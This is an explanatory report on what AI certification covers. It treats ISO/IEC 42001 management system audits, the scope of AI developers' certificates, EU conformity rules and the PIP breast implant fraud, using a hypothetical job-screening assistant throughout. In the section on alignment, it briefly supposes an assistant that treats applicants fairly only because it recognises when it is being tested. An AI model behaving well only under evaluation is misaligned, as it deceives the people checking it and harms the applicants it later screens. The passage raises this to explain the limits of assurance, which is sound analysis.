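# What AI standards assess: organisations, system lifecycles, products and models

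## What a standard can be about

A certificate for AI may cover the company behind a product, the way the company works, the product itself or the trained model inside it. Two sellers can therefore both truthfully say that their AI is certified and mean different things.

A standard here means a published technical document. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) says that standards specify requirements, guidelines or characteristics of "a product, service, process, or system". Two of the main publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which issue many standards jointly, such as ISO/IEC 42001. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, and its web page *Conformity assessment* refers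 anyone who wants one to an outside certification body.

### The thing examined

Suppose a firm sells an assistant that screens job applicants. An employer uploads the applications for a vacancy, and the assistant summarises each one, compares it with the job description and suggests whom to interview. The firm pays another company, the supplier, for access to a general-purpose language model rather than training its own. It adds its own instructions, a connection to the employer's files and a screen for the recruiter. AI systems often consist of parts from different makers in different countries, as the International Chamber of Commerce notes.

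An assessor who wanted to check "the AI" would first have to choose a unit of assessment, meaning the thing to which the requirements apply and about which the assessor reaches a verdict. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000:2020), the international vocabulary for this work, calls it the "object of conformity assessment" and defines it as the "entity to which specified requirements apply". Its examples are a product, process, service, system, design, set of data, claim, person or organisation, or any combination of them. The definition first appeared in the 2020 edition. The vocabulary grew out of a short list of terms for certifying traditional manufactured goods, where the object was usually obvious.

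Four units of assessment matter most for AI, and the largest is the organisation. An assessor of the recruitment firm would read its policies, interview its staff, and find out who approves a release and what happens after a complaint. In principle, the assessor could do all this without testing the assistant on a single application. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, applies at this level.

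A standard can also cover a process, or in AI the whole lifecycle of a system. The assessor follows the assistant from design and data collection through testing and use to retirement. This soon means looking outside the firm, because the supplier collected the training data and trained the model. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives guidance organised around this kind of work.

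The system is the assistant that the recruiter uses, which includes the model and the firm's instructions, tools and interface. An assessor would give it applications and examine the shortlists, or check whether a recruiter can overrule it and whether it keeps usable records. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems in listed high-risk uses, including recruitment.

Finally, a standard can be about the model alone, the trained component that the supplier provides. The same model may also be used in a homework tutor and a programming tool. Someone testing it at the supplier's offices probably knows nothing about recruitment, let alone this firm's instructions.

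Evidence about one of these levels applies only partly to the others. Suppose the supplier's tests show that the model treats men and women alike when it compares written profiles. The firm then instructs it to favour unbroken employment, and the shortlists begin to disadvantage people who took parental leave. The supplier's result was correct, but its tests did not cover the firm's instruction. Conversely, a firm can add enough checks and human review to an unreliable model that the system performs acceptably in its one narrow job, but a buyer could infer little from this about how the model would perform in any other.

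### Requirements and guidance

Some standards only give guidance, so nobody can be certified against them. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* divides management system standards (MSS) into two types. Type A standards contain requirements, and an organisation can claim to conform to them. Type B standards contain only recommendations or supporting information. A document that contains both requirements and guidance counts as Type A. The two types often come in pairs. For example, ISO 50001 sets requirements for managing energy use, and ISO 50004 advises on how to meet them. ISO lists its AI management system standard as Type A, and a document in preparation on societal concerns and ethical considerations in AI as Type B.

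In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility or capability. If a document says "the organisation should test for bias", a firm that doesn't test has breached nothing, and an auditor would have no finding to record. A company that says it "follows" a guidance document may well be telling the truth, but no certificate can confirm it.

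ISO/IEC 17000 defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated" and notes that it can be detailed or general. An assessor checks a detailed requirement by measuring and comparing, but relies on professional judgement to decide whether a general one is met. Much of what people want from AI, such as fairness or adequate human oversight, starts out as a general requirement, so the quality of the verdict depends on the assessor's judgement.

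### Who does the checking

The vocabulary in ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessors by their relation to the object they assess. A first party is the person or organisation that provides the object, or that is the object. If the recruitment firm tests its own assistant, that is first-party assessment, even if the firm hires a consultant to run the tests. A second party has a user's interest in the object. Examples include an employer that examines the assistant before buying it, a consumer group, and a regulator that protects consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

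After checking against a standard, a first party makes a *declaration*, while only a third party issues a *certification*, so "self-certified" is, strictly, a contradiction. The vocabulary has no special term for a second party's statement. Under ISO and IEC's drafting rules, committees are to leave open who does the checking, so that a manufacturer, a purchaser or an independent body can all apply the same text, and the existence of a standard therefore doesn't show which of them checked.

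Independence also has limits. ISO/IEC 17000 defines it as freedom from another's control or authority, and a certifier can meet that definition even if its income comes from its clients' fees. The rules for certifiers allow conflicts of interest as long as the certifier resolves them so that they do not harm its work. Accreditation bodies add a second layer of checking by attesting that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, but they examine the certifier, not the firm's assistant.

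### Certifying management and certifying products

Certifiers of management systems and certifiers of products follow different rules. A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records that an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. Certifiers of these systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), certification shows that the management system conforms to the specified requirements, that it "is capable of consistently achieving its stated policy and objectives", and that the organisation has put it into effect. The organisation sets the policy and objectives itself, within any limits imposed by the standard against which the system is certified. Certifiers carry out an audit, gathering information about how the organisation works and comparing it with the requirements.

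These rules cover every type of management system, whether for quality, the environment or AI. Before their predecessor, ISO/IEC 17021, appeared in 2006, certifiers of quality systems and of environmental systems used separate guides, and expectations of auditors varied by sector and region, according to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an article from the American National Standards Institute.

Product certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17065, and their statement is about the product. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012) defines a product broadly as the "result of a process" and includes software among its examples, so the definition covers AI systems. Some certification schemes test a sample product, assess the maker's quality system, and then keep testing samples from the factory and the open market. Others test at the start and again at intervals. The least demanding schemes test only a single specimen,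 called the "type". Two certified products may therefore have received very different amounts of scrutiny, and a buyer has to look up the scheme to find out how much each received.

ISO/IEC 17065 also covers services and processes. A certifier could in principle assess a defined way of building or testing AI as a process, much as certifiers today assess welding or heat treatment.

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, lists the standards for testing laboratories, inspection bodies and management system auditors as indispensable references. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management system certifiers, lists only two vocabularies. A product certifier may therefore use an audit of the maker's management as part of its assessment, but a management system certifier has no general duty to test what the organisation makes.

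ISO 22000 is a standard for managing food safety, and a factory can be certified to it. *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), warns that certification does not mean that the factory's products are certified, or that it will never have to recall one. The warning carries some weight because ISO publishes the standard and might be expected to promote it. Because certification does not cover products, ISO had long since told companies certified to its quality and environmental standards, ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, to keep the certification marks off products and packaging, in a leaflet on advertising certificates (ISO, 2003).

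A management certificate is still relevant to the product. IAF and ISO also write that a certified system should give confidence in the organisation's ability to provide safe food consistently. This infers good results from good management, and the strength of the inference depends on how well people understand the way one leads to the other. Canneries know what temperature kills which bacteria and how long it must be held, so a record showing that staff did this is strong evidence that the food is safe. People understand much less about how an AI company's management affects the behaviour of its models.

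### How European product law uses standards

European product law makes these tools a legal route to market. Under the "New Approach", which EU ministers approved in 1985, a law sets only the essential requirements that a product must meet, preferably as results to achieve. European standards bodies then write harmonised standards with the technical detail. According to the European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a product that complies with these standards enjoys a presumption of conformity with the requirements they cover. Manufacturers may take another path, but must then prove that the product meets the law, more often than not with an outside assessor involved. When the assessment is complete, the manufacturer declares conformity and affixes the CE mark. The AI Act applies this scheme to high-risk systems, and the Commission has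 asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The presumption begins only when the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, and the burden of disproving conformity then falls on the authorities.

A CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement, and what was examined to support it depends on the law for that sector, which selects from a set of assessment procedures called modules. These range from the manufacturer controlling its own production to an outside body assessing the full quality system and examining the design. The European Commission says the modules include quality systems because certifying every item of a mass-produced good would make little sense. The framework may change. In June 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) was briefing members on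 a forthcoming "European product act", under which the Commission has grouped its reviews of the rules on products, standardisation and market surveillance.

### Alignment and the replaced model

An AI is aligned if it does what it should. Some people define alignment by behaviour, and call a system aligned if, across the situations it meets, it acts as its users, its developer and the wider public could reasonably want. Others define it by motivation, or its equivalent in a machine, and call a system aligned only if training has given it the right aims. A model that behaves well for the wrong reason can meet the first definition but not the second. For example, a screening assistant might treat applicants fairly in every test because it has learned to treat applicants fairly, or because it has learned to recognise tests. Its scores would be the same in either case, and the difference would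 affect applicants only after testing. Alignment assurance is evidence and argument, which others can check, that a particular AI is aligned well enough for a stated use.

The vocabulary of conformity assessment allows a certificate of alignment if somebody states the requirement, which could be a general one, but the evidence is difficult to provide. ISO/IEC 17000 distinguishes *verification*, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from *validation*, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A test report on an AI can be verified, but alignment assurance also needs validation, because the buyer cares about how the assistant will handle applicants it has not yet processed. Assuring alignment in the motivational sense also requires determining a model's aims, and there is no settled procedure for doing so.

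Suppose that six months after the firm starts selling its assistant, the supplier replaces the model with a newer one. The firm's policies and staff haven't changed, and the recruiter sees the same screen. The new model may be better on most measures but still rank the same candidates in a different order, or respond differently to an instruction that the firm had tuned for the old one.

Product certification developed in response to a different concern, that a mass-produced kettle might not match the one tested in the laboratory. Copies of software are identical, but an update can change them all at once. In this case the update comes from a company that may have no certificate and no contract with the certifier.

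Certification rules provide for changes after a certificate is issued. Certifiers repeat their checks at intervals, which they call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw a certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 requires clients to tell the certifier about changes to the certified product, and replacing the model inside an AI assistant would very likely count as such a change. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also has a clause on clients giving notice of changes, but it covers the certification of a firm's management system, which may be unchanged when the model is replaced.

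## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying an organisation's management system

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI it develops, sells or uses. ISO/IEC (2023) describe it as the world's first standard for AI management systems. It applies to organisations of any size, including sole traders. The firm that sells the recruitment assistant, the supplier of its model and an employer that uses the assistant could each seek a certificate.

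ISO sells the text, but India has adopted the standard without changes, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces it in full. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO uses the same clause numbers and titles in its other management system standards, so a company that holds a certificate for quality (ISO 9001) or information security (ISO/IEC 27001) will recognise most of the structure.

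### From context to improvement

Clause 4 covers the organisation's context. The recruitment firm would record what the assistant is for, what part the firm plays in making and running it, and who has a stake in it. These interested parties include applicants as well as the employers who pay for the assistant. The firm must determine what they require and which of these requirements it will address through the management system. It then sets the system's scope, meaning the activities to which the later clauses apply.

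Under clause 5, on leadership, top management must adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. Management must also make someone responsible for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting on its performance.

Clause 6, on planning, contains most of what is specific to AI: the risk assessment, the impact assessment and the choice of controls. Here the firm also sets its AI objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". Clause 7 covers support, such as money, competent staff and record-keeping.

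Under clause 8, on operation, the firm carries out its plans and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes come up. Under clause 9, on evaluation, it decides what to measure and how, audits itself, and has top management review the results.

Clause 10 covers improvement, particularly what an organisation must do after it fails to meet a requirement. Suppose a recruiter notices that the assistant has been ignoring every CV laid out in two columns. Besides fixing the software, the firm would have to deal with the consequences, which presumably include applicants whom employers have already turned down. It would also have to find the cause, check whether other layouts could lead to the same failure, and confirm later that the fix worked.

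### Risks, impacts and controls

Under clause 6, the organisation sets its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The recruitment firm might accept a small chance that the assistant overlooks a qualified applicant, but not a pattern of overlooking more women than men. The firm then identifies risks that affect its AI objectives, estimates each risk's likelihood and its consequences for the firm, individuals and society, and compares the results with its criteria. It must design the process so that repeated assessments give consistent and comparable results.

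In the AI system impact assessment, the firm must work out how the assistant could affect individuals, groups and societies, both when employers use it as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. Guidance in Annex B suggests considering effects on people's legal position and life opportunities, and Annex D lists employment among the sectors in which organisations might apply the standard. A competent assessment of the assistant would probably cover parents returning from leave, and recruiters who accept every suggestion without reading the applications. The firm must consider the results in its risk assessment, but it decides whether to share them with anyone outside.

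The firm chooses measures, which the standard calls controls, to change the risks it will not accept as they stand. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings. They include a process for staff to report concerns about the organisation's AI and a way of recording where data came from. Most require the organisation to define, document or establish something. The control on data quality, for example, requires the organisation to write its own quality requirements and ensure that its data meet them.

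An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls. It determines which controls it needs to address its risks, compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any it needs, and adds its own if Annex A falls short. It records the necessary controls in a *statement of applicability*, along with its reasons for including or excluding controls. The risk assessment can justify an exclusion if it shows that the control is unnecessary and no outside rule requires it. The recruitment firm doesn't train models, so it might exclude some controls on data for development, but it would find it harder to justify excluding the control on suppliers.

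Designated managers then approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. The detailed guidance in Annex B is even less strict than the list of controls, because an organisation can depart from it without giving reasons.

### How far the standard reaches into a system

Certification covers the management system, but nine of the 38 controls concern the development and lifecycle of individual AI systems. They range from objectives and specifications to testing, release, monitoring and event logs. An auditor who checks these controls will see a good deal of evidence about the assistant itself.

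The control on testing requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate the system, and to specify criteria for using these measures. According to Annex B, the evaluation can use acceptable error rates, and the organisation should have a set of requirements that a system meets before release, but the annex gives no figures for either. Under the guidance, if a system misses its criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage the shortcomings, which can include reconsidering the performance requirements.

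One example in Annex B is the F1 score, a common measure of how well a system picks out the right items. For the assistant, precision (P) would be the share of recommended applicants who are suitable, and recall (R) the share of suitable applicants whom it recommends. The score combines them as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If 80% of the recommended applicants are suitable, and the assistant finds 60% of all the suitable ones, F1 is about 0.69. A firm with a minimum of 0.65 would release this assistant and one with a minimum of 0.75 would not, but both could conform to the standard because it lets each organisation set its own minimum. The score also doesn't show whether the suitable applicants it misses come mostly from one group, so the firm would have to measure that separately.

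ISO/IEC 42001 therefore sets no minimum level of accuracy, fairness, safety or alignment for a system. Annex C suggests eleven objectives that an organisation might adopt, including fairness, robustness and safety, but none concerns the aims that a model has acquired in training. The word "alignment" appears in the title of one control, which is about keeping AI objectives consistent with the organisation's other policies. A developer could adopt alignment of its models as an objective and define tests for it, and an auditor could then check that the developer had run them. However, both would have little guidance on whether the tests were good beyond general advice, such as that assessments should resemble real use as closely as possible.

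### What auditors do

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added rules specific to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). NABCB, India's accreditation board, assesses certifiers using its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that sets out both standards clause by clause.

The client proposes the scope of certification, which can be small. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from an industry group called the AIQI Consortium, confirms that a single department can count as the organisation. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the client has addressed its dependence on services that lie partly outside the scope. The recruitment firm could leave the supplier's training of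 the model out of scope, but its risk assessment would still have to cover its reliance on that model.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors review the documented design of the management system, including the policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, under ISO/IEC 42006 as quoted by NABCB, they confirm that in practice the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They also determine whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. According to a note in the general rules, this is not a legal compliance audit.

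Auditors interview staff, watch processes and read records, and their report carries a disclaimer that they saw only a sample of the available information. The rules do not require them to run the client's AI on test cases, although they may add methods beyond those required. BSI, a large certifier, markets such testing as a separate service. Its *AI management system certification* (2025) offers "Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing" alongside certification.

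Before the audit, the client tells the certifier whether it has to withhold any confidential evidence, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that evidence. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

When auditors find that the client has not met a requirement, they record a *nonconformity* and the evidence for it. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it can accept a plan to correct it. The people who carried out the audit must not be the ones who decide whether to grant the certificate.

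A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier makes a surveillance visit at least once every calendar year, except in years with a recertification audit, and the first visit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. These visits need not cover the whole management system, but they always include complaints, the client's internal audits and a review of any changes. The recertification audit in the third year covers the whole system. The certifier can also visit at short notice, or unannounced, to investigate a complaint or respond to a change.

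Most of what ISO/IEC 42006 adds concerns the certifier's competence and independence. Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years and have at least one year's experience with AI. One year is not much preparation for questioning the engineers of a leading AI developer, but the team as a whole must be competent in the client's field and can bring in technical experts. Team leaders normally need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For a transition period, information security audits can count instead, presumably because few people had yet audited an AI management system.

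A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits. BSI sells an optional assessment before certification that identifies gaps. Under ISO/IEC 42006, such an assessment can establish the scope and the client's readiness, but the certifier may not recommend specific solutions.

Under the new rules, the certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and state that it does not authorise the client to label products, processes or services.

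### What AI developers' certificates cover

AI companies' certificates differ a good deal in scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one in November 2024 that covers four services: Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several developers; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which converts speech to text. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page for customers, says that the certificate covers the company's AI management process for these services and that customers do not become certified by using them. If the recruitment firm obtained its model through Bedrock, it would still need its own audit, although AWS suggests that its certificate may make this easier.

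AWS's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings. A customer can take this as evidence that AWS had kept its management system running, but not as a test result for any model on Bedrock.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its certificate in more general terms. Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman, the firm that also certified AWS, had certified the company's "AI management system". Anthropic presents the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It lists testing and monitoring, to verify that systems behave as intended, as part of that framework. The announcement names no product or model, and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate.

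An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, and refers users of the consumer products to another page. This suggests that the company has commercial customers in mind, but the page doesn't state the certificate's scope. It is therefore not a sound basis for concluding that the auditors excluded the consumer products, or that they examined how Anthropic trains its models.

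ServiceNow, which sells software for running a company's internal processes, publishes its scope statement in full. The certificate covers the management system supporting "ServiceNow AI", including agents and tools that use the company's own models and those of third parties. It lists the company's roles as AI producer and AI provider, and cites a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025. The audit therefore covered how ServiceNow manages the third-party models it builds into its products, but the certificate is not evidence of how other companies trained those models.

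Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports a similar case, in which the Microsoft service includes models from OpenAI. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* names the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI.

None of these descriptions identifies a version of a model. A buyer who wants more detail can ask the company for its statement of applicability, which shows which controls it left out and why. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere and valid until October 2028, cites version 1.2 of the statement, from June 2025, so a buyer knows which version to request. Companies could also publish scope more plainly. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists its enterprise products in a grid against three security and privacy audit programmes, so a customer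 can see which audits covered each product.

Certifiers' advertising can claim more than their audits support. The BSI brochure says that certification "demonstrates ethical AI practices", but an audit of the kind described in ISO/IEC 42006 supports a narrower claim, that the organisation has a working system for managing AI and follows it.

### The recruitment firm and its new model

An auditor at the recruitment firm would first read the policy, the impact assessment and the statement of applicability. In stage 2 she might pick two of the assistant's eight releases from the past year. For each release, she would ask for the test results, the release criteria that applied at the time and the name of the manager who approved it. She might also talk to the person who handles complaints and look at what the firm knows about its model supplier.

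Suppose the impact assessment lists applicants with career breaks as a group at risk, and the firm had planned to compare their results with everyone else's before each release. The test records compare men and women but do not cover career breaks. The auditor has a clear finding, because the firm did not follow its own plan. If the impact assessment had never mentioned career breaks, she would have to argue that the assessment itself was inadequate, which is harder to establish from a firm's files. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to know the risks of the client's business sector, and that knowledge would help her make this argument.

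When the supplier replaces the model, the firm may not have to tell its certifier. Its contract requires it to report, without delay, anything that may affect whether its management system keeps meeting the standard. The examples in the rules include new owners, the departure of key staff, a different scope and major changes to processes. They do not include a new model inside the assistant, though the list is not exhaustive. The certificate remains valid if the firm's way of managing AI stays the same.

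The new model should create a good deal of work inside the firm. Clause 8 requires new risk and impact assessments when significant changes arise, and the firm must control the products and services it gets from outside. It would probably also retest the assistant against its release criteria. The standard does not define "significant", so the firm must first decide whether the change qualifies and may later have to defend that decision to the auditor.

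The supplier may also change the model without telling anyone. The firm must review the consequences of unintended changes, but it first has to learn of them, either by monitoring the model itself or by requiring the supplier in its contract to report them. According to the AIQI Consortium, no widely adopted standard fully addresses how to keep performance consistent when developers retrain a model or change the underlying technology.

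If the firm does none of this work, the certifier may not find out until the next surveillance visit, which could be most of a year away. By then employers may have used thousands of shortlists from the new model. The auditors would record a nonconformity, and the certifier would suspend the certificate if the failure was serious or persistent. The firm can lose its certificate for handling the replacement badly, but not simply for replacing the model.

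### Arguments for and against this level

Suppliers may replace models more often than auditors visit. A certificate for one version of a model would lose much of its value with the next release, but a management system certificate can cover how a company handles every release. For example, Anthropic released new models in the nine months between the announcement of its certification and the October 2025 entry for it in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025).

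A buyer can hold a valid certificate and still have no evidence about the model now in use. Defenders of the standard can answer that a firm with a working management system will have a recent risk assessment and test results to show a buyer who asks. That is a fair answer for a large employer with some bargaining power, but it does little for an applicant, who has no contract with the firm and may not know it exists.

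Certifying a management system also establishes who is responsible. ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to accept the remaining risks, and the organisation to look for the cause when something goes wrong. Testing a model cannot show whether anybody would act on a complaint. But outsiders rarely see the evidence, because certifiers must keep most of what they learn confidential and the standard requires organisations to share their controls with interested parties only "as appropriate". A court or regulator could still demand the organisation's records.

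A stronger objection is that the organisation sets its own objectives and risk criteria. For example, two firms might sell the same hiring assistant, but one will not release a version that overlooks more than 2% of qualified applicants, while the other tolerates 10%. If both have documented their reasoning and kept to their limits, both can earn the certificate, and it will look the same to an employer choosing between them. The AIQI Consortium adds that even a new organisation not yet fully operational may be able to obtain certification if it can show that suitable policies and procedures are in place. Such an organisation might be certified when its products have hardly been used.

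The organisation's freedom has limits. Its policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, which would include laws against discrimination in hiring. Its risk assessment must consider consequences for individuals and societies, not only for the organisation's profits. The certifier must also ensure that the assessment adequately reflects the client's activities, so a firm that found no risks in screening job applicants should not pass the audit.

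Another defence is that a standard meant for hospitals, banks and sole traders could not sensibly set one error rate for all of them. This explains the missing threshold, but the employer choosing between the two assistants still doesn't have one. European lawmakers faced a related problem with the AI Act, which is about particular systems and the harm they could do. ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, which the Slovenian Institute for Standardization has issued as *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). But Europe's standards bodies wrote a different standard, EN 18286, for quality management under the Act.

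Evidence is needed to show whether well-managed companies make safer products, and the scandal over PIP breast implants, whose maker had a certified quality system, gives reason for caution. ISO/IEC 42006 notes in its introduction that a product certification scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same things twice. A scheme for recruitment software could accept the certificate as evidence of how the firm manages its AI, set its own limit on overlooked applicants, and test the software against it.

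## The PIP breast implants: a certified quality system and a defective product

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, made silicone breast implants. From October 2002 until March 2010, it filled many of them with a cheap gel not approved for that use. Throughout those years, its quality system had the approval of TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

According to *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, a Le Quotidien du Médecin report on the later court cases, PIP sold nearly a million implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010. The same report gives an estimate of 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America, and about 30,000 women with the implants in France. PIP used both approved and unapproved gel, so some of these women probably received the approved kind, but a woman could find out which she had only by having the implants removed.

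### What the auditors examined

Under EU law, PIP could not put the CE mark on its implants until a notified body had assessed them. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country designates to do these assessments, and most are private companies. PIP hired TÜV to assess its quality system, from design to final inspection, and to examine the design file for the implants. TÜV's task was therefore wider than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, although its factory visits worked in much the same way.

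According to a 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*), TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. It certified the design in March 2004, after breast implants had moved into a higher risk class, and again in May 2009. The file specified a gel from the American company Nusil.

According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, TÜV assessed the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every assessment in advance and never physically examined an implant. *Le Quotidien du Médecin* reports 13 checks up to January 2010, none of which found a breach.

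Accounts differ on whether the auditors looked at PIP's business records. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that TÜV never audited them. The French courts found that the auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009, based on what the auditors told criminal investigators. If so, the evidence was available to them, because PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but did not invent purchases of Nusil gel to replace them. In 2004 it bought no Nusil gel and made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it.

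An auditor who picked a few orders and checked that staff had placed, received and stored each one correctly could easily miss the problem. It appears only when somebody adds up the orders and compares the total with the number of implants leaving the factory.

### How the fraud came to light

Surgeons raised the first concerns in about 2006, according to the UK's Department of Health. In 2008 the British regulator noticed more reports of ruptures and raised them with PIP and the notified body, but the increase was attributed at the time to PIP's higher sales and improved reporting. That was plausible, since higher sales would lead to more ruptures even if the rupture rate stayed the same. TÜV later told the French courts that PIP's rupture rate had been in line with other makers' until late 2009.

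The French regulator, now called ANSM, inspected PIP's factory from 16 to 18 March 2010. ANSM's *PIP Breast Implants* (2013) states that the regulator acted after a surgeon alerted it and incident reports increased, which PIP could not explain. ANSM's *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2011) reports that the inspectors found a different gel from the one in the manufacturing files, and that the regulator suspended the sale and use of the implants on 29 March. PIP went into liquidation the next day, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence.

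### Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the 1993 directive on medical devices required of a notified body.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect a manufacturer's business records. But once it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left the conditions for damages to national law.

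It is unclear where the evidence would come from. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen think it very unlikely that a certifier would discover a fraud like PIP's through announced inspections alone. They add that certification isn't designed to detect fraud and depends largely on firms being willing to follow the rules. Schmitt lost her case in June 2017, when the German court found that the facts she had put forward gave no basis for holding that TÜV knew or should have known of the fraud before she received her implants.

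### The French rulings

French courts took a decade to settle whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) retried the case and found against TÜV.

In a second, larger action, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence also found against TÜV. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety while medical experts assessed their injuries (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

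On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of fault in that action final. It agreed that the mismatch between PIP's purchases and its output, in records the auditors admitted checking, was evidence that the implants might not comply. That evidence justified an unannounced visit. The judges held that such a visit would necessarily have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have been enough. Following *Schmitt*, the court did not require certifiers to compare every client's purchases with its output.

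TÜV had argued that professional standards, including the 2006 version of ISO/IEC 17021, required only periodic audits and sampling unless it had signs of a problem. It also said that matching gel to implants was complicated because PIP bought many materials, made other products and held stocks. TÜV called the fraud "undetectable" after the 2018 ruling, according to Medical Xpress' *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018). An official French report gives this some support, since it concluded that even an unannounced inspection might not have worked against such an elaborate deception, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fraude et défaillances*. But PIP went a whole year without buying the main ingredient, which is hard to describe as undetectable.

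The 2023 judgment left open how much TÜV must pay. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants carrying the CE mark from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent that part of the case to an appeal court in Lyon, then ruled again on TÜV's liability in January and June 2024 (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

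### What EU law changed

The European Parliament approved a new regulation on medical devices in April 2017, two months after *Schmitt*. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen observe that the regulation contains all the duties Schmitt had claimed TÜV was already under. A notified body must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and take samples to check against the design file. It must also check that the manufacturer's use of raw materials is consistent with the number of finished products.

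According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would make surveillance audits less frequent and limit unannounced audits to cases where there is cause. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry group, argues that the proposal keeps the core oversight and focuses it on the greater risks. But PIP's purchasing records contained cause for an unannounced audit for years, and the auditors who checked them did not act on it.

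### Whether certified organisations do better

PIP was a single, dishonest company, so its case does not show what a certificate usually indicates. Researchers study that by comparing many certified organisations with similar uncertified ones. Any difference may be due to selection, meaning that organisations that already perform well are more likely to seek certificates. It may also arise because the work of getting and keeping a certificate improves them.

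Some of the best evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard since replaced by ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. BSI, which sells certification, says the study covered roughly 300 certified sites. The researchers found that the standard attracted sites that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

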